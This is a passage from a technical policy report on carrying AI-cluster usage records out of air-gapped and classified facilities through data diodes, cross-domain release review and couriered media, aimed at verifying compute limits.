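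Before sending a packet, a computer normally sends a request over the local network to find out which device holds a given address. A diode blocks the reply, so an administrator can enter that device's hardware address by hand, or the proxy can address the packets to every device on the link.

On the other side of the diode, the receiving proxy uses the position numbers to put the packets in order and fill gaps from repeated copies. It writes out each group when all its packets have arrived. The last packets contain the sending proxy's digest. The receiving proxy hashes what it has received and, if the two digests match, forwards the file to the verifier over the internet.

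The receiving proxy is an ordinary internet-connected computer, so an attacker may well break into it. The attacker could then alter or delete the file, though neither would help them reach the cluster. They could compute a new digest to match an altered file, since the digest protects only against accidental damage, but the operator's signature would expose the change. A deleted file would leave a gap in the daily counter.

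### Getting by without acknowledgements

The sending computer cannot detect when a packet is lost on a diode. The operator learns of a failed transfer only if someone outside notices and reports it another way, such as by phone. Software for diodes therefore has to lose as few packets as possible and send enough extra data to replace any that are lost.

Packets can go missing even on a few metres of fibre between two computers. Story and den Besten found that 99.99% of the losses in their Linux tests happened after the packets had arrived. Incoming packets wait in a buffer (a small area of memory) until the receiving program reads them. The default Linux buffer holds 213 kB and fills in 1.7 milliseconds at a gigabit per second. If the program spends longer than that writing earlier data, the buffer overflows and the computer discards new packets. Of 18,484 failed transfers in 400,000 trials,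 only eight had no overflow.

The best remedy is a receiving program that reads packets in one thread (a part of a program that runs alongside the others) and writes them out in another. At 500 megabits per second, a program that did both in one thread completed 32.62% of transfers, while one with a separate writing thread completed all 10,000. A larger buffer also helps. On Mac computers, increasing it from 213 kB to 8.4 MB raised the success rate for small packets at the same speed from 0.35% to 100%. On Linux, a program needs administrator rights to get the larger buffer.

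Rate limits prevent overflow by giving the receiver time to keep up. For the program with the separate thread, a limit of 500 megabits per second eliminated the few failures that occurred at full speed. But the single-threaded program succeeded 99.61% of the time with no limit, far more often than at 500 megabits per second. A lower rate is therefore not always more reliable, and an operator should test the chosen rate on its own machines.

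Story and den Besten could not explain the remaining losses, about one packet in 50 million. These losses came in clusters, with up to 109 packets dropped in one transfer, and most overflow losses were clustered too. If a program sends each packet twice in a row, a single cluster can destroy both copies. By default, pydiode sends a group of 100 packets and then repeats the whole group. The two copies of each packet are therefore 100 places apart, and the file survives the loss of up to 100 packets in a row.

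Repetition doubles the amount of data sent. Forward error correction can recover lost packets while sending less data, by adding repair packets that the receiver uses to rebuild the missing ones. In the simplest version, one repair packet covers two data packets and has a 1 wherever their bits differ. If packet A contains 1010 and packet B contains 0110, the repair packet contains 1100. If B is lost, the receiver compares A with the repair packet in the same way and gets 0110.

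Practical codes extend this to many packets. The open-source program UDPcast can add 32 repair packets to every 128 data packets, and the receiver can then recover the data from any 128 of the 160. Another program, lidi, from the French government's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, by default adds repair data equal to 2% of the original. That gives each block of about 500 packets roughly ten repair packets, and a cluster of losses can easily exceed that number. Among the transfers with overflows at that setting, those that failed had a median of 57 overflow errors and those that succeeded had a median of 2.5. Raising the repair data to 50% prevented every failure.

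An operator that exports only the 112-byte daily statement needs none of this. The statement fits in one packet, so the sending proxy could transmit it every minute all day, for a total of 161 kB. A burst of losses lasting a fraction of a second could affect at most one or two of the 1,440 copies, so only a day-long outage would stop the statement from arriving.

### How well the $70 diode worked

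Story and den Besten sent one gigabit (125 MB) of random data across their diode 10,000 times for each configuration and checked whether it arrived intact. The table shows results on two small Linux PCs, including those for netcat, a basic networking tool with no protection against loss.

| Program | Protection against loss | Transfers that succeeded | Average time per gigabit |
|---|---|---|---|
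| netcat | None | 93.89% | 2.07 s |
| UDPcast | Limit of 750 Mbit/s only | 76.99% | 1.90 s |
| UDPcast | Same limit, 32 repair packets per 128 | 100% | 3.98 s |
| lidi | 2% repair data (the default) | 99.29% | 1.11 s |
| lidi | 50% repair data | 100% | 1.61 s |
| pydiode | Each group sent once, no rate limit | 99.62% | 1.21 s |
| pydiode | Each group sent twice, no rate limit | 100% | 2.35 s |

At these speeds, the hypothetical cluster's nightly 288 MB would cross in 3.7 seconds with lidi at 50% or 5.4 seconds with pydiode sending everything twice, so the link is fast enough to export even the full records. It would be too slow only for Cankaya's upper bound of 55 terabytes of network hashes a day, which would need about 5.1 gigabits per second around the clock, five times the link's capacity before any repetition.

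A configuration that succeeds 10,000 times in a row could still have a true failure rate of up to about 0.03%, at 95% confidence. The cluster's file is 2.3 times as large as the test file. If the risk grows with size, the operator could expect at most one failed export in about four years. That is acceptable because the operator can keep the file and send it again.

How the software fails may matter more than how often it fails. After a failed transfer, lidi's receiving program never exited, and in one trial UDPcast's receiving program was still waiting several hours later. On an unattended link, a stuck program could also block the following nights' exports, so the receiving proxy needs a time limit and an alarm. The Mac computers themselves crashed after 35, 48 and 71 hours of repeatedly sending very large streams.

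The operator also has to trust the program that runs on the high side. Story and den Besten counted 1,887 lines of code in pydiode, 7,709 in UDPcast, and 3,592 in lidi, which also depends on 887,355 lines of third-party code. Reviewers at a classified facility could realistically read all of pydiode but hardly all of lidi and its dependencies, so pydiode looks like the better choice here, even though it is slower.

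These tests measured reliability but not resistance to attack. An ordinary network cable also connected the two test computers so the experiment could run automatically, which no real installation could allow. The study does not show whether expensive diodes are more reliable, because their makers do not publish reliability figures.

### Links that return a status bit

Some manufacturers offer a way around the missing acknowledgements. OPSWAT (2021), a security company, describes one-way gateways with "assured delivery mechanisms" and reports that defence and intelligence facilities have used them for decades. The term could mean that a gateway sends a lot of repair data, that only its sending proxy acknowledges the file, or that the far side returns a signal. A buyer who wants a strict diode has to ask which of these designs a product uses.

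The simplest design with a return signal uses a separate wire to send back one status bit, which is 1 if the file arrived intact and 0 if the sender should try again. This is much less dangerous than a normal network connection because a single bit leaves almost no room for the kind of malformed reply that threatened the power-grid operator.

A status bit can still help an attacker who already has malware inside, perhaps from a tampered update. If the attacker also controls the receiving proxy, they can make it report false failures in a pattern that the malware reads as instructions. With one status bit per night, even a short command would take weeks. With one per packet, sending the cluster's nightly file would let about 550 bytes in, enough for an encryption key and a list of search terms. The malware could also use the bits to check whether stolen data had reached the outside.

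Designers can reduce this risk by allowing one bit per file and returning it at a fixed time, so its timing carries no extra information. In the 1990s the US Naval Research Laboratory worked on a related problem with the Pump, a device that passes data from a less secret network to a more secret one. The sender needs acknowledgements, but their timing could leak information from the more secret network, so the Pump partly randomises that timing.

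For usage records, a status bit doesn't seem worth even a small risk. A strict diode is enough, because the operator can repeat a short statement all day and resend a larger file after the verifier phones.

### What US nuclear plants do

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, has a cybersecurity rule (10 CFR 73.54) that requires plants to provide "high assurance" of adequate protection against cyberattacks, up to the most severe attack the NRC expects a plant to withstand. The rule also requires defence in depth, which means having several layers of protection so that the failure of one does not expose the plant. Regulatory Guide 5.71 describes one acceptable way to meet the rule, but plants may use another if they can justify it.

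The NRC issued the current version of the guide, Revision 1, in February 2023. The Federal Register notice, *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2023), presents it mainly as a clarification and update. The wording on diodes given here comes from the public draft, *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2022), which NRC staff could still amend before issuing the final guide.

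The draft gives an example of an acceptable design with five nested security levels. The systems that matter most for safety and security belong in Level 4, the innermost. Data may flow only outward from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2. The NRC prefers to have hardware enforce one-way flow, such as a link with its transmitter in the higher level and its receiver in the lower. However, the draft allows a lower-level system to start communication with a higher-level one as an exception if the plant fully justifies it and analyses the risk. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, says in *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Power Plants* that critical plant systems sit behind air gaps or hardware-based isolation devices.

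An AI operator could copy this design by putting the chips and their log server in Level 4, a site monitoring network in Level 3 and the company's offices in Level 2. Usage records would then cross two diodes on their way out. If a technician mistakenly connected a cable around one diode, the other would still block traffic from the offices.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that advises the NRC, was among those pressing for hardware enforcement. An NRC staff report from June 2021 quotes the committee's recommendation that links from systems of high safety significance to less important ones should be one-way and "not implemented in software". The committee also objected that the NRC reviewed these links "too late", only when a plant applied for its operating licence.

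Gavrilas (2023), in *Response to SRM-CTH210414-NSIR, Issuance of Regulatory Guide 5.71, Revision 1*, told the commissioners that the revision was partly a response to these concerns, but she described a modest change. The new guide refers to a separate guide on computers in safety systems and discusses how applicants could use design features to meet the cybersecurity rule. Her memo doesn't mention a general requirement for hardware diodes.

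The committee's point about timing seems right, and it applies equally to AI data centres. Sandia National Laboratories' *Design of Defensive Cybersecurity Architectures for Sodium Fast Reactors* (2026) assigns a reactor's systems to graded security zones and notes that this can begin at the system-level design phase. A company planning a new cluster could decide early where its records will leave the building and keep every other cable away from that boundary. At an existing site, the company would first have to find the cables already there.

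The NRC has since published another cybersecurity draft, *Draft Regulatory Guide DG-5103* (2026), for public comment. It proposes revising a different guide, Regulatory Guide 5.96, and is not yet a final staff position, so it gives no reason to treat the advice in Regulatory Guide 5.71 as superseded.

### Ways around a diode, and how updates get in

In the 2022 draft, the NRC warned that a data diode alone does not provide adequate protection. It listed four ways for an attacker to get around one: the supply chain, portable media and devices, wireless connections, and physical presence at the site. All four exist at an AI cluster. The hypothetical cluster's servers, switches, cooling controls and 10,000 chips all came from outside, and technicians regularly bring in laptops and replacement parts. Many off-the-shelf components also contain radios that the buyer didn't request.

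The NRC gave the same advice about systems with no data connections. An infected drive or diagnostic tool can still compromise them, so plants should protect them as carefully as connected systems. An AI operator that keeps its air gap instead of installing a diode must also guard against infected drives and tools.

Equipment behind a diode also needs occasional software updates, which the diode blocks. The draft allows updates by another route if the plant uses several different measures to ensure that they contain no known malware and have not been altered on the way. Checking a digital signature can show that an update has not been altered. Ruling out malware is harder, because a scan for known malware will miss anything new. Portable media are an obvious route for updates, but they raise problems of their own.

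AI clusters probably have to open this inbound route more often than a reactor's safety system does, because drivers, firmware and training software change frequently and the operator may also want to bring in new data or models. Any of these deliveries could carry malware. An outbound diode closes one path into the facility but leaves this one, the busiest, open.

Before relying on a diode, someone also has to confirm that it is the only connection. The draft describes a physical inspection in which staff start at a critical device and trace every communication connection to its end, looking for undocumented links. The same inspection would suit an AI facility, where a forgotten maintenance line to an equipment supplier would let data bypass the diode.

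### Why an outbound diode does not keep secrets

The nuclear precedent is reassuring about attacks from outside but offers little guidance on secrecy. The International Society of Automation's *Building a Resilient World* describes diodes as carrying "critical, yet less confidential" data out of industrial control systems. Plant engineers send out temperatures, pressures and pump speeds so that other staff can analyse them. Little harm follows if a stranger intercepts a pump's speed, but the plant may have a serious problem if a stranger changes it. An outbound diode suits this situation because it blocks the inbound traffic that could make such a change.

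At a classified cluster, secrets can still leak out through the same diode. Story and den Besten note that a system that lets no information out keeps its secrets even if an attacker has compromised it. An operator who installs an outbound diode gives up this guarantee.

Suppose a foreign intelligence service hides malware in a driver update, and the operator installs it. If the cluster has no outbound link, the malware can search the files, but the results stay inside until someone carries them out or some other lapse lets them out. With an outbound diode, the malware can disguise the results as a usage record and send them that night. The missing return path does not stop it because it does not need a reply.

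A diode still makes stealing data harder. The GCSB points out that one-way links force incoming and outgoing data onto separate paths, so an attacker cannot easily use the same path to launch an attack and get information out. An intruder with a two-way connection can look around, change plans and try again. Malware behind a strict diode cannot receive new instructions through the link, so the attacker has to decide in advance what it should look for and how it should disguise what it finds. That requires knowing a good deal about the facility, though a capable state may have other ways of finding out.

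A second diode pointing inward, like the link Cankaya proposes for the verifier's challenges, could undo this advantage. If the same computer inside handles both diodes, an attacker who controls both outside ends effectively has an ordinary two-way connection. Carrying the verifier's 32-byte random number in on paper would avoid the problem.

The GCSB also advises agencies to monitor the volume of data that crosses a diode, because an unexpected change may indicate malicious activity. This works best for small exports. If the cluster should send exactly 161 kB a day, one extra kilobyte is suspicious, but nobody would notice it in 288 MB of records. pydiode also makes monitoring harder because it fills quiet periods within a transfer with repeated data and padding to keep its speed steady. A monitor that measured only how busy the fibre was would show little change if malware replaced this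 filler with its own data.

An operator that exports only digests could also replace the gigabit link with a much slower one. A one-way serial line at 9,600 bits per second would send the 112-byte statement in about a tenth of a second. Malware could still send stolen data over the line, but far more slowly.

Neither monitoring nor a slow line can detect a file that has the expected size but the wrong contents. The power-grid operator can accept that limitation, but the operator of a classified facility has to examine the contents on the high side, before the file reaches the sending proxy, because the diode will transmit whatever the proxy gives it and nobody can retrieve the data afterward.

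## How do classified networks approve data for release?

A data diode transmits whatever reaches it, so a classified network needs a separate release review to decide what data may reach the diode. Governments usually build this review into a cross-domain solution, an approved system that checks and transfers data between networks of different classification.

### Why moving data from high to low is harder

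A file that moves from the low side to the high side may carry malware, and software can reduce that risk without understanding the file. For example, converting a Word document to a PDF removes any hidden program and keeps the text. When a file moves from the high side to the low side, the danger is that its text reveals classified information, and the same conversion would leave in a sentence that names a secret project.

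A filter or reviewer has to know what is secret to stop that sentence. Searching for forbidden words catches careless mistakes, but *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019), a guide from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, warns that it will not stop someone who hides data on purpose. There are effectively unlimited ways to hide one message inside another, so a system that handles complex files can only reduce how much gets through. A leak is also harder to repair than a malware infection, because an operator can rebuild an infected computer but cannot take back a secret that a foreign government has learned.

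### One statement's journey

Suppose the hypothetical cluster is classified Secret, and the operator wants to send its daily statement (date, counter, root digest and signature) to a verifier on an unclassified network. Four times a year, the statement also gives the total training chip-hours for a past quarter. The steps below follow the Australian guide and the more detailed rules in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for gateways* (2025). Real systems arrange these steps in different ways.

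**Fixed format.** The operator and the network's security staff agree on a list of fields in a set order, with no room for comments. Government and military systems already exchange messages this way. Each message includes a field for its classification, which the cross-domain solution checks against what the destination may hold. A short line of fields has few places to hide data, unlike a word-processor file, where data can be hidden in fonts, deleted text or thumbnail images.

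A field-by-field filter blocks everything by default and passes only data that matches its rules. Here the date must be the previous day's, the counter must have gone up by one, and the quarterly total must be between zero and 22.08 million chip-hours, the most that 10,000 chips can run in 92 days. The root is harder to check, because a 32-byte hash looks just like a stolen 32-byte encryption key. The Australian Signals Directorate tells agencies to decrypt encrypted files for checking and to block files they cannot inspect. A hash cannot be decrypted, but a filter on the high side can recompute the root from the stored records and compare the two. A match shows that the root came from those records, but the records could still contain data hidden in their random salts.

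**Rebuilding the file.** The system discards the original file and writes a new one from the values it has checked, which removes any stray bytes. For complex documents, it takes the file apart, removes whatever does not fit the specification and assembles a clean copy. Rebuilding can invalidate a digital signature, because even one added space changes the signed data. The operator can avoid this by signing a fixed layout that the rebuild always reproduces, or by signing after the rebuild.

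The Australian Signals Directorate accepts data for release if they conform to a security policy set in advance, or if a knowledgeable person approves them using tools that reveal hidden content. It cautions that people are unreliable at finding hidden content without such tools, and become less reliable as the data get longer or more frequent. If a filter finds something suspicious, the file stays in quarantine until someone decides whether to release it.

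The approved statement crosses a one-way data diode to the less classified network, with a proxy at each end of the diode. Some designs put the checks between two diodes. The system also monitors the size and timing of what it sends. If a component fails, the system should stop sending rather than let unchecked data through.

The system keeps an audit record of what it passed, what it blocked and any change to its settings. Australian agencies must compare a sample of these events with their transfer policies at least every three months to find failures that went unnoticed.

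### What governments require of these systems

In the United States, an office of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the requirements for cross-domain solutions and oversees their testing. The NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* describes the office's strategy, Raise the Bar, which applies to every cross-domain solution that protects US classified information or is sold for export. The office keeps its standards on Intelink, a government network, so outsiders cannot check a design against them.

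In the Pentagon briefing *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, Adam (2024) says that the office updates Raise the Bar every year to address new threats and newly found weaknesses. A system must be on the office's approved list, known as the baseline, before an agency can deploy it. Laboratories test new and modified systems, and testers then check the installation on site. After approval, systems need regular patches, compliance visits and yearly reaccreditation. Top Secret intelligence networks may follow a different approval process.

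Adam estimates that building a new system takes two to five years or more and costs millions of dollars. He recommends buying an existing one where possible, perhaps with new rules for the particular data. This approach seems well suited to a short statement with a fixed layout, which mainly needs a new set of rules.

US agencies also use Special Publication 800-53, a public catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Control AC-4, information flow enforcement, requires a system to enforce approved rules about where information may go, and SC-7, boundary protection, requires it to monitor and control communications at its edges. Optional additions to AC-4 cover content filters, human review and one-way hardware, and an addition to SC-7 blocks traffic unless a rule permits it. A separate instruction adapts the catalogue to national security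 systems and has a supplement for cross-domain solutions, dated February 2023. Scott Coleman, a vice president at the diode maker Owl Cyber Defense, correctly writes that AC-4 and SC-7 "align with hardware-based one-way solutions", but neither control requires a diode by default.

Australia publishes more specific rules. If an agency uses a one-way gateway between a SECRET or TOP SECRET network and the internet, the Australian Signals Directorate requires the gateway's diode to "complete a high assurance evaluation". A parallel rule covers one-way gateways to any other network. The $70 diode that Story and den Besten built would therefore not qualify. A diode alone is also not enough, because a SECRET or TOP SECRET network needs a full cross-domain solution wherever it meets a network in another security domain. That solution may carry data in both directions on isolated paths. Agencies must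 consult the directorate when planning a cross-domain solution and follow its directions. They must also test the gateway at least every six months and have it assessed at least every 24 months.

This is an elaborate system for sending one short statement a day. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests that an agency first consider sharing an existing system, reducing its need for transfers or using existing transfer procedures. Nick Bachicha of Sandia National Laboratories counts carrying data by hand, or "sneakernet", as cross-domain transfer. However, Adam lists fewer leaks and infections from removable media as one reason to install a cross-domain solution. A classified site that already has one should probably use it for usage records, but the records alone would rarely justify building one.

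### Which fields could be secret?

An official has to decide what is secret before a filter can enforce that decision. Executive Order 13526, which set the US rules in 2009, allows officials to classify information if it falls into a listed category, such as military operations or intelligence activities, and if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. The same number can therefore be harmless at one site and secret at another. The table shows how that test applies to six fields a usage record might contain, where "user unit" means the organisation that ran the job.

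| Field | When it could be secret | Version that is easier to release |
|---|---|---|
| Chip count | The site's size or existence is secret, or a daily count of working chips would reveal damage | Number of registered chips |
| Hours | Daily changes follow military operations | Quarterly total, released after a delay |
| Total operations | Combined with hours, it reveals how efficiently the chips run | Whether any training run passed the limit |
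| Workload label | The label names a project or a target | A code for training, inference or idle |
| User unit | It links a unit to an AI capability | None; leave it out |
| Timestamps | They match outside events, such as a raid | The quarter only |

The chip count is probably the least sensitive field if the government acknowledges the site and bought ordinary commercial chips. The supplier already knows roughly how many it sold, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would put the number in a register anyway.

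The name of the unit that used the computers is the item in the log most likely to be secret. It is also the least useful to a verifier, because a limit on computation applies regardless of who did the computing. Replacing the name with a code gives limited protection, because if "Unit 7" appears in the records every time a particular submarine leaves port, an analyst will soon work out who Unit 7 is.

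A verifier enforcing a training limit needs workload labels to tell training from inference, but even the three codes can reveal sensitive information. If a cluster trains for a year and then switches to inference, its operator has probably put a new model into service. Quarterly totals make the date of the switch less precise but do not hide the switch itself.

The operator can still record all six fields in full detail, since only the root and the coarser figures leave the site.

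### Classification by compilation

Unclassified items can become classified when combined, which officials call classification by compilation. The executive order allows this when the combination reveals an association or relationship that the individual items do not, and that association or relationship meets the usual standard for classification.

Two fields of a usage record can together reveal sensitive information. Suppose a cluster reports 212,400 chip-hours and 7.6 × 10^23 operations for one day. That is about 3.6 × 10^18 operations per chip-hour, or half an H100's peak speed according to the figures Scher and colleagues use. If the result later rises to 5.0 × 10^18, or 70% of the peak, an analyst learns that the operator has found a much more efficient way to run its models. A government might publish either field alone but want to keep that improvement secret.

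Compilation can also happen over time and across sites. Suppose a government releases quarterly training totals for twelve sites. After three years it has released 144 totals, none of which reveals anything by itself. An analyst who compares them with the published dates of naval exercises may find that one site is always busiest in the quarter before an exercise, and conclude that it works for the navy.

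A filter that checks each statement separately cannot catch this, because each one follows the rules. A human reviewer has the same difficulty unless they look at everything the government has already released. Even then, they cannot control what others publish about the site, such as its electricity use.

An agency could use this argument to refuse almost any release, since someone might always combine a figure with other information. The order limits that by requiring the combination to reveal something new that itself warrants classification. It also forbids officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law, so an agency could not lawfully classify a usage record just to hide a banned training run. An outside verifier would have trouble proving that motive, so it is better to settle whether usage records are classified before anyone has an embarrassing one to hide.

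### Approving the statement in advance

US agencies already write classification guides, which list types of information and give the level for each, so that staff can mark documents consistently. A guide for the hypothetical cluster might contain these entries:

- The number of registered chips is unclassified.
- The cluster's total training chip-hours for a calendar quarter are unclassified if the operator rounds them to the nearest 10,000 and waits 60 days after the quarter ends.
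- The daily root digest is unclassified if every record has its own salt.
- Totals for shorter periods, and any breakdown by user, are Secret.
- The complete series of permitted statements, over several years and from all reporting sites, is unclassified.

The last entry deals with compilation. Before approving the series of statements, officials would have to consider what a foreign analyst could learn from all of them together. If that is too much, they should make the totals coarser or the delay longer from the start, because they cannot recall statements already released.

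With the guide in place, the cross-domain solution could release each statement without a new review, because the statement conforms to a policy set in advance. A person would still have to review any change to the format and any statement that failed a check. The permitted range should be wide enough that every truthful total passes. Otherwise, the verifier could infer from a delay that something unusual had happened.

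Rounding changes the verifier's figure by at most 5,000 chip-hours, less than 2% of the 280,000 that a training run at the draft treaty's limit would need. Rounding also leaves only 2,209 possible totals, so malware that chose the number freely could hide about 11 bits in it, less than two letters of ordinary text. If the operator used a Merkle sum tree, the exact total would have to stay on site, where the checker could confirm that the released figure was a correct rounding.

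Several officials would have to agree. Under the executive order, the guide needs written approval from an official who is responsible for the programme or oversees classification for the agency, and who can classify information at the guide's highest level. A cluster with several users may need more than one such approval, because an intelligence agency that rents time on a military cluster still controls its own secrets. Work on nuclear weapons would bring in the Department of Energy, which handles that information under a separate law. The agency would probably need a further review before giving the statements to an outside body, because unclassified information is not automatically public. Foreign disclosure officials would also have a say if the verifier were foreign or international.

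The technical connection needs its own approval from the officials responsible for the networks at each end, and Adam warns that there may be several such officials. The verifier has no authority over what a government classifies, but it should take part in designing the format, since officials working alone may approve a statement too vague to be used for enforcement.

Military networks have long exchanged fixed-format messages, so the filtering is the easy part. Sending data to a body that looks for violations, and that may include the government's rivals, is much less common. Approving the release would still be politically difficult with a guide, but the government would have to make that decision only once instead of every day.

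### What AI companies can see of classified use

A verifier might also try to get usage figures from the companies whose models run on classified networks. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025). TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* reports that Anthropic's Claude was at first among the few models available in classified settings, largely through Palantir's Maven platform.

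The list of suppliers then changed quickly. Anthropic wanted its contract to restrict mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on terms allowing "all lawful purposes" and designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (Noury, 2026, *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*). TechSpot's list also includes Oracle. The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7, the Pentagon's labels for computing environments that hold classified data, but SiliconANGLE (2026) found it unclear which products the agreements included.

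OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) is the most detailed published account of how a supplier might check that a customer follows its terms. The company rules out using its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions. It supplies the models only through the cloud and runs its own safety software there, including classifiers (programs that sort requests or answers, for example to flag a forbidden use). Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances also take part. OpenAI says this arrangement will let it "independently verify" that nobody uses the models for these purposes, and that it could end the contract if the government broke the terms.

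OpenAI does not say whether prompts, request counts or classifier alerts ever leave the classified network, who reviews the alerts, or whether anyone outside would hear about a violation. Its cleared staff can presumably see some of this information on that network, but a clearance does not entitle them to remove it. Sending even a monthly count to the company's ordinary offices would require a release decision.

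Other suppliers may see less. Nvidia's agreement centres on its open Nemotron models, which a customer can run without any connection to Nvidia. Google's agreement reportedly permits "any lawful government purpose", according to Telegraph India's *Pentagon signs deals with top AI firms for classified networks*, which cites the technology news site The Information. Such broad terms would leave Google few restrictions to check beyond the law. Noury doesn't mention usage reports to the companies or any method of checking compliance.

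AI companies' contracts with the Pentagon may explain how classified networks approve data for release, but the public versions have large gaps. The Intercept sued for the documents and received more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). One contract reflected OpenAI's deployment on classified networks. In September 2026, the outlet was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies.

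Even the wording of the OpenAI contract is in dispute. One released version calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates", according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). OpenAI says that this was a draft and that it rejected the clause. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. If outsiders cannot establish what the parties signed, they have little chance of checking compliance.

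Public figures on the amount of use are just as limited. In September 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, estimated that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He did not say whether he was counting users, systems or computation.

Cloud companies may be a better source of chip-hour counts than model developers. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle provide the computing environments, and cloud companies usually charge by use, so their invoices may already carry some counts out of classified networks. If so, part of the release problem has been solved, though nobody has described the solution publicly. Invoices would not cover a cluster that a government owns and runs.

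## How are records carried out on removable media or paper?

An operator can keep its air gap and still export usage records by having someone carry them out of the building. Classified sites have moved data this way for years. In June 2025, the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs US military networks, announced a faster replacement for what it called "sneaker-net" work, such as burning CDs by hand (DISA, 2025).

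The industrial security rule, Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets US contractors' general duties for protecting classified material. The detailed procedure comes from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees contractors' classified computers. Its manual (DCSA, 2020) calls a copy from a more classified system to a less classified one an "assured file transfer". The agency has since revised the manual, but the transfer steps in the 2020 version had barely changed from those in the *Assessment and Authorization Process Manual*, which the agency issued a year earlier under its former name, the Defense Security Service. A government-run cluster would follow its own agency's instructions.

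### Copying a month of records to disc

Suppose a contractor runs the hypothetical cluster at the Secret level, and officials have agreed to release its full usage records once a month. At 288 MB a day, thirty days of records come to 8.64 GB, which would fit on 13 CDs or two DVDs.

The discs must be new, because a used one may still hold traces of deleted files. Even on a new disc, a file rarely fills the last block of storage it occupies, and *Trusted download*, an older guide for contractors, warns that this slack space may contain random bytes of classified data from the computer's memory. The operator should therefore compare the whole disc, including the space between files, with the data they meant to write. Write-once discs are the best choice because nobody can add to them after the last session. DCSA requires write protection, which a memory stick offers only through a switch or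 software.

An unclassified air-gapped site can use a much lighter procedure. NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025), a two-page guide for industrial sites, gives retrieving log data as an example use of portable media. It recommends that organisations buy and manage their own media and treat anyone else's as untrusted. An operator would therefore probably refuse a drive from the verifier. The verifier would lose little, because the operator's digital signature protects the records on any drive.

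At a contractor's classified site, only a data transfer agent may copy anything to removable media. The contractor trains the agent and appoints them in writing using DCSA's *Data Transfer Agent (DTA) Authorization Form* (2020). The agent, a manager and a security officer sign the form. The manager promises to order transfers to a less classified system "only when absolutely necessary", and the log must include a justification for each one. A law or treaty requiring monthly records would presumably be sufficient justification.

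The agent cannot write to a disc until the security manager or a representative switches on permission, according to DCSA's *NISP Authorization Office (NAO)*, a page of guidance for contractors. For a transfer to a less classified system, two authorised people must also be in the room from start to finish.

The agent scans the disc for viruses, creates an empty folder to keep out other files, and saves the records there as plain text. DCSA's procedure allows only five formats (plain text, web pages and three kinds of image). It bars programs and requires compressed archives to be decompressed before transfer, so the operator cannot zip the 8.64 GB to make it smaller.

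For the review that follows, the manual tells staff to examine all the files, "not just random samples", and to consider whether the files together reveal more than each does alone. Thirty days of records come to 43.2 million entries. At one second each, a reader would need 12,000 hours, or about six working years, and the second person would have to be present throughout. The manual recommends an automated review tool over a manual checklist, and here that is the only realistic choice. A program can quickly check that each entry has a registered serial number, a permitted interval, between 0 and 10 busy minutes and one of three workload codes, and pass the exceptions to a person.

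The salts cause a different problem because a reviewer cannot distinguish a random salt from stolen data, and DCSA's procedure for Unix computers treats any unintelligible data in a text file as classified. The salts would probably have to stay in the facility. The verifier could then add up the hours on the disc, but it would have to be inside the facility to hash the records and compare them with the digests it already holds.

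After writing the discs, the agent confirms that they contain only the intended files and compares each file with its original. If a disc contains any unintended data, the operator must treat it as classified and may not use it for a release again. The agent then labels the discs with their classification and fills in the log, which lists the date, the person who requested the transfer, the files and their formats, the source and destination, the number of copies and both people who took part. The Defense Security Service's *Checklist for NISP contractors connecting to DoD networks* also calls for recording the name and serial number of the computer that wrote the disc. With these records, an investigator can trace a disc to one computer and two people if secrets later turn up where they should not.

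### Custody on the way to the verifier

Anyone carrying the discs out must then pass the guards. The eCFR's *Safeguarding classified information*, a section of the government's online text of the industrial security rule, requires contractors to deter and detect the unauthorised removal of classified material. Employees with a legitimate reason to remove it need authorisation to pass through designated exits, where notices warn that guards may inspect belongings. Contractors may inspect only a random sample of people, so the checks discourage smuggling more than they prevent it.

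Once officials release the records as unclassified, the courier rules for classified material no longer apply, and the operator could mail the discs. The records need stricter custody if the agreement lets a cleared verifier receive them while they are still classified. The contractor may then appoint a cleared employee as courier. The courier carries a photo badge and a copy of the inventory, and keeps the package with them at all times. The contractor checks the inventory before departure and on return, and must arrange any overnight storage in advance at a government site or a cleared contractor's facility. For Secret material inside the United States, the contractor's overseeing agency may instead approve an overnight delivery company that tracks its packages, and the company does not need a clearance.

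The eCFR's *Transmission*, part of a separate rule on classified information, requires sending methods that reveal tampering and prevent accidental access. For documents containing Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons information, the rule on FindLaw requires two sealed, opaque envelopes and a receipt. The inner envelope shows the classification, and the outer one does not indicate it. The transmission rule on CustomsMobile allows a locked briefcase as the outer layer for hand-carried material, but the Department of the Interior's *Instructions to Courier* do not.

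When records cross a border, another section of the industrial security rule in the eCFR requires a numbered courier certificate valid for one journey, and the contractor must seal the package in front of a US government representative. The recipient must report a courier who is more than eight hours late. If no signed receipt comes back within 45 days, the sender must follow up. If customs officers insist on opening the package, the courier asks them to confirm in writing that they did.

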